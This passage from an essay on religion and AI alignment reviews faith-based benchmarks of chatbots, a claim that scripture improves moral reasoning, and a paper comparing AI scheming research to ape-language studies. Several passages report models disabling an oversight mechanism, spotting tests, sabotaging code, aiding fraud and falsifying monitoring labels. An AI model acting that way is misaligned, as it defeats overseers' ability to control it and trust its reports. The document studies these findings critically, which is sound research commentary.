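The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so a high score in one area can't fully make up for a low one elsewhere. Even if the Faith average had stayed at 79 under the Christian criteria, the overall score would have been about 66. Most of the drop therefore comes from questions about subjects like money and happiness, where the Christian judges looked for ideas such as stewardship or joy amid suffering.

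One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model presented forgiveness as a way to heal and suggested journaling and therapy. The Christian judges preferred an answer that quoted Ephesians and recommended prayer and perhaps a pastor. But the person hadn't mentioned a religion. A Jewish or atheist user might well prefer the first answer, and many Christians would be happy with it too.

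Skytland and colleagues conclude that models have a default worldview, which they call "procedural secularism". They are right that advice to journal and see a therapist isn't neutral. But the 17-point drop measures the difference between two marking schemes, and the Christian scheme gives credit for theology that the questions don't ask for. A Buddhist scheme would probably produce a drop too, even if the models answered as well as possible without knowing who was asking.

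The paper does not test the obvious remedy, a one-sentence instruction to answer from a Christian perspective, but proposes doing so in later work. If that instruction restored most of the points, a church could solve the problem for its members without asking a developer to change anything.

The paper argues more broadly that alignment is a "formation problem", because chatbots slowly teach people what to value. This is a serious idea, and close to Leo's worry about imitated care, but single answers can't show how chatbots affect people's values.

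The judging also has problems. Two OpenAI models ranked the chatbots consistently on a sample of questions, but models from one company may share the same blind spots. Human experts reviewed the questions, but Gloo's plan to have theologians and pastors mark the answers is also still for the future. Gloo hasn't released the full set of questions or the models' answers, so outsiders can't re-mark the answers.

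### Which religions do models favour?

Four religious universities, Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, have built a test for AI models that covers many faiths. Baylor's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) describes it as hundreds of real ethical questions, taken from ChatGPT transcripts and from members of faith communities. The group tried it on 14 models, and nearly all of them left religion out. The group also surveyed 1,125 Americans, most of whom expected religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. Baylor names no funder.

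The survey is better evidence than an expert-written rubric because it records the public's views. But it covers only Americans, who are more religious than people in most other rich countries. People can also expect to see religion discussed without wanting a chatbot to bring it up when they ask about their mother's care.

The group's test of conversion is more useful to developers. It checked whether models encourage people to join some religions and discourage them from joining others. Nearly every model leaned towards Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses. xAI's Grok had the strongest biases, and models from Anthropic and Meta had the weakest. A general preference for secular language can't explain this pattern, since that preference would affect every religion alike. Developers can also consider the bias a fault without holding any belief about God.

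It is still hard to decide what the right result would be. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, so a model that mentions this to a prospective convert may seem biased when it is giving relevant medical information. Readers would have to see the answers to tell which it is, but Baylor's announcement doesn't include examples or the size of the biases.

The consortium also reports that only 0.2 per cent of more than 12,000 papers on AI bias, or about 24, deal with religious bias. Bias is a central subject of AI ethics, so technical researchers have apparently paid little attention to religion even as a basis for unfair treatment, let alone as a source of ideas.

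### Does scripture make a model behave better?

The Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, run by Tim Hwang, has made a more direct claim. In *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, a *Washington Post* article, Bill Drexel reports that the institute's working papers found that giving a model scripture to read improves its moral reasoning scores. Drexel is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and was writing as an advocate. He gives no figures, funder or description of the experiments, so his article is weak evidence for the effect.

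The most important comparison would be with other texts. If Marcus Aurelius or a hospital's code of ethics raised the scores just as much, the improvement would come from serious moral writing in general, not from anything special about the Bible.

A better score might not mean better conduct either. Drexel points out that professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues in other departments, and concludes that in people, at least, learning about ethics doesn't seem to produce ethical behaviour. He means this as an argument for religion over secular ethics, but it also implies that the institute has measured the wrong thing, since ethicists would do well on a moral reasoning test.

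Drexel's other suggestions are closer to alignment work. One is to give models something like the doctrine of original sin, so that they distrust their own apparently good intentions. Researchers could train this habit and test whether it reduces sabotage or blackmail. Claude's remarks about its own conflicts of interest suggest that the habit might not take much training.

### What chimpanzees have to do with scheming

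The most useful humanistic criticism of alignment research in this period may have been a secular one from inside the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), whose twelve authors all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming here means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals".

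The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe at home, in clothes and nappies, and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Observers took this as a new phrase, though she may have noticed some water and then a bird.

Herbert Terrace, another psychologist, began as an enthusiast who hoped that his own chimpanzee, whom he named Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. But he recorded every session, and when he reviewed the recordings he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence used only five different signs and was a long request for an orange. Random signing until the orange arrived would explain it as well as grammar would. After Terrace published his results, funding for the research collapsed.

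Summerfield and colleagues blame the problems in animal-language research on hype, researchers who were too close to their animals, reliance on anecdotes without control conditions, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models then disabled an oversight mechanism. The instruction may have cued this behavior, as a trainer's prompt can cue an animal. The natural control is to run the same scenario without the instruction.

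The paper gives several reasons to expect scheming in principle, and it treats the risk as serious enough to need better evidence. The comparison with apes is limited, because AI experiments are easier to repeat. Terrace couldn't raise Nim again with different trainers, but anyone with access to a model can run a scenario a thousand times and change one sentence.

Any good course on experimental method teaches the need for controls, but the history also shows careful people fooling themselves because they had grown fond of their subjects. That is relevant to Anthropic's talks. Cootsona noticed that the staff were visibly pained by the way some users abuse Claude, and those staff decide what to make of a model that writes "I am broken." Their concern may be justified, but feeling sure of it doesn't show that it is, since Washoe's foster parents would have felt just as sure.

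The reminder tool could have a similar problem. If Claude is offered a tool for recalling its ethics in the middle of a task, it may suspect that somebody is testing its ethics. Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that models are good at distinguishing tests from ordinary conversations. So some of the improvement might disappear in real use, where misbehaviour would matter most.

It is unclear whether the paper changed how people study scheming. Case studies are still common. In July 2026 Anthropic published four, about models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified monitoring labels or coached whistleblowers. A case study can show that something happens, but not how often, or whether the set-up caused it.

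### What the tested ideas had in common

| Idea | Furthest step with public evidence | Who took it there |
|---|---|---|
| A mentor as an external conscience | Tested | Anthropic |
| Religious advice on the constitution | Discussed | Anthropic |
| Olah's questions for the Church | Discussed | Olah |
| Shared principles for companies | Discussed | The Faith-AI Covenant |
| A Christian account of flourishing | Tested | Gloo |
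| Equal treatment of different faiths | Tested | Four religious universities |
| Scripture as a moral influence on models | Tested | Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence |
| Lessons of ape-language research | Discussed | UK AI Security Institute |

In every case that reached testing, the people who wanted to try the idea could also run the models, so no theologian had to persuade a sceptical engineer at another institution. Agre's attempt to bring Heidegger into AI failed at that step. David Wingate, who leads the four universities' research, is a professor of computer science.

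The testers also had something to measure. Anthropic already had tests for misaligned behaviour and only had to add a tool, while Gloo adapted its own earlier benchmark. Razeghi similarly got as far as a formula for Gadamer's idea by attaching it to a standard measure of error. The Faith-AI Covenant has no such measure, and it is hard to see what result would show that its principles had worked.

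No one had to settle a religious question first, either. An atheist can count how often Claude misbehaves with and without a reminder, or check whether a model treats someone who wants to become a Sikh the same as someone who wants to become a Catholic. The disagreement over what to tell a person in despair is different, because a developer who wants Claude to give one answer has to either decide whether people have souls or avoid the subject.

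These conditions favour ideas that are easy to try over those that matter most. One announced experiment also can't show how often such ideas succeed, because Anthropic chose what to announce, and companies have more reason to publicise a promising result than a failed one. If researchers tried five other suggestions from the talks and none worked, the scholars who made them may not be free to tell anyone.
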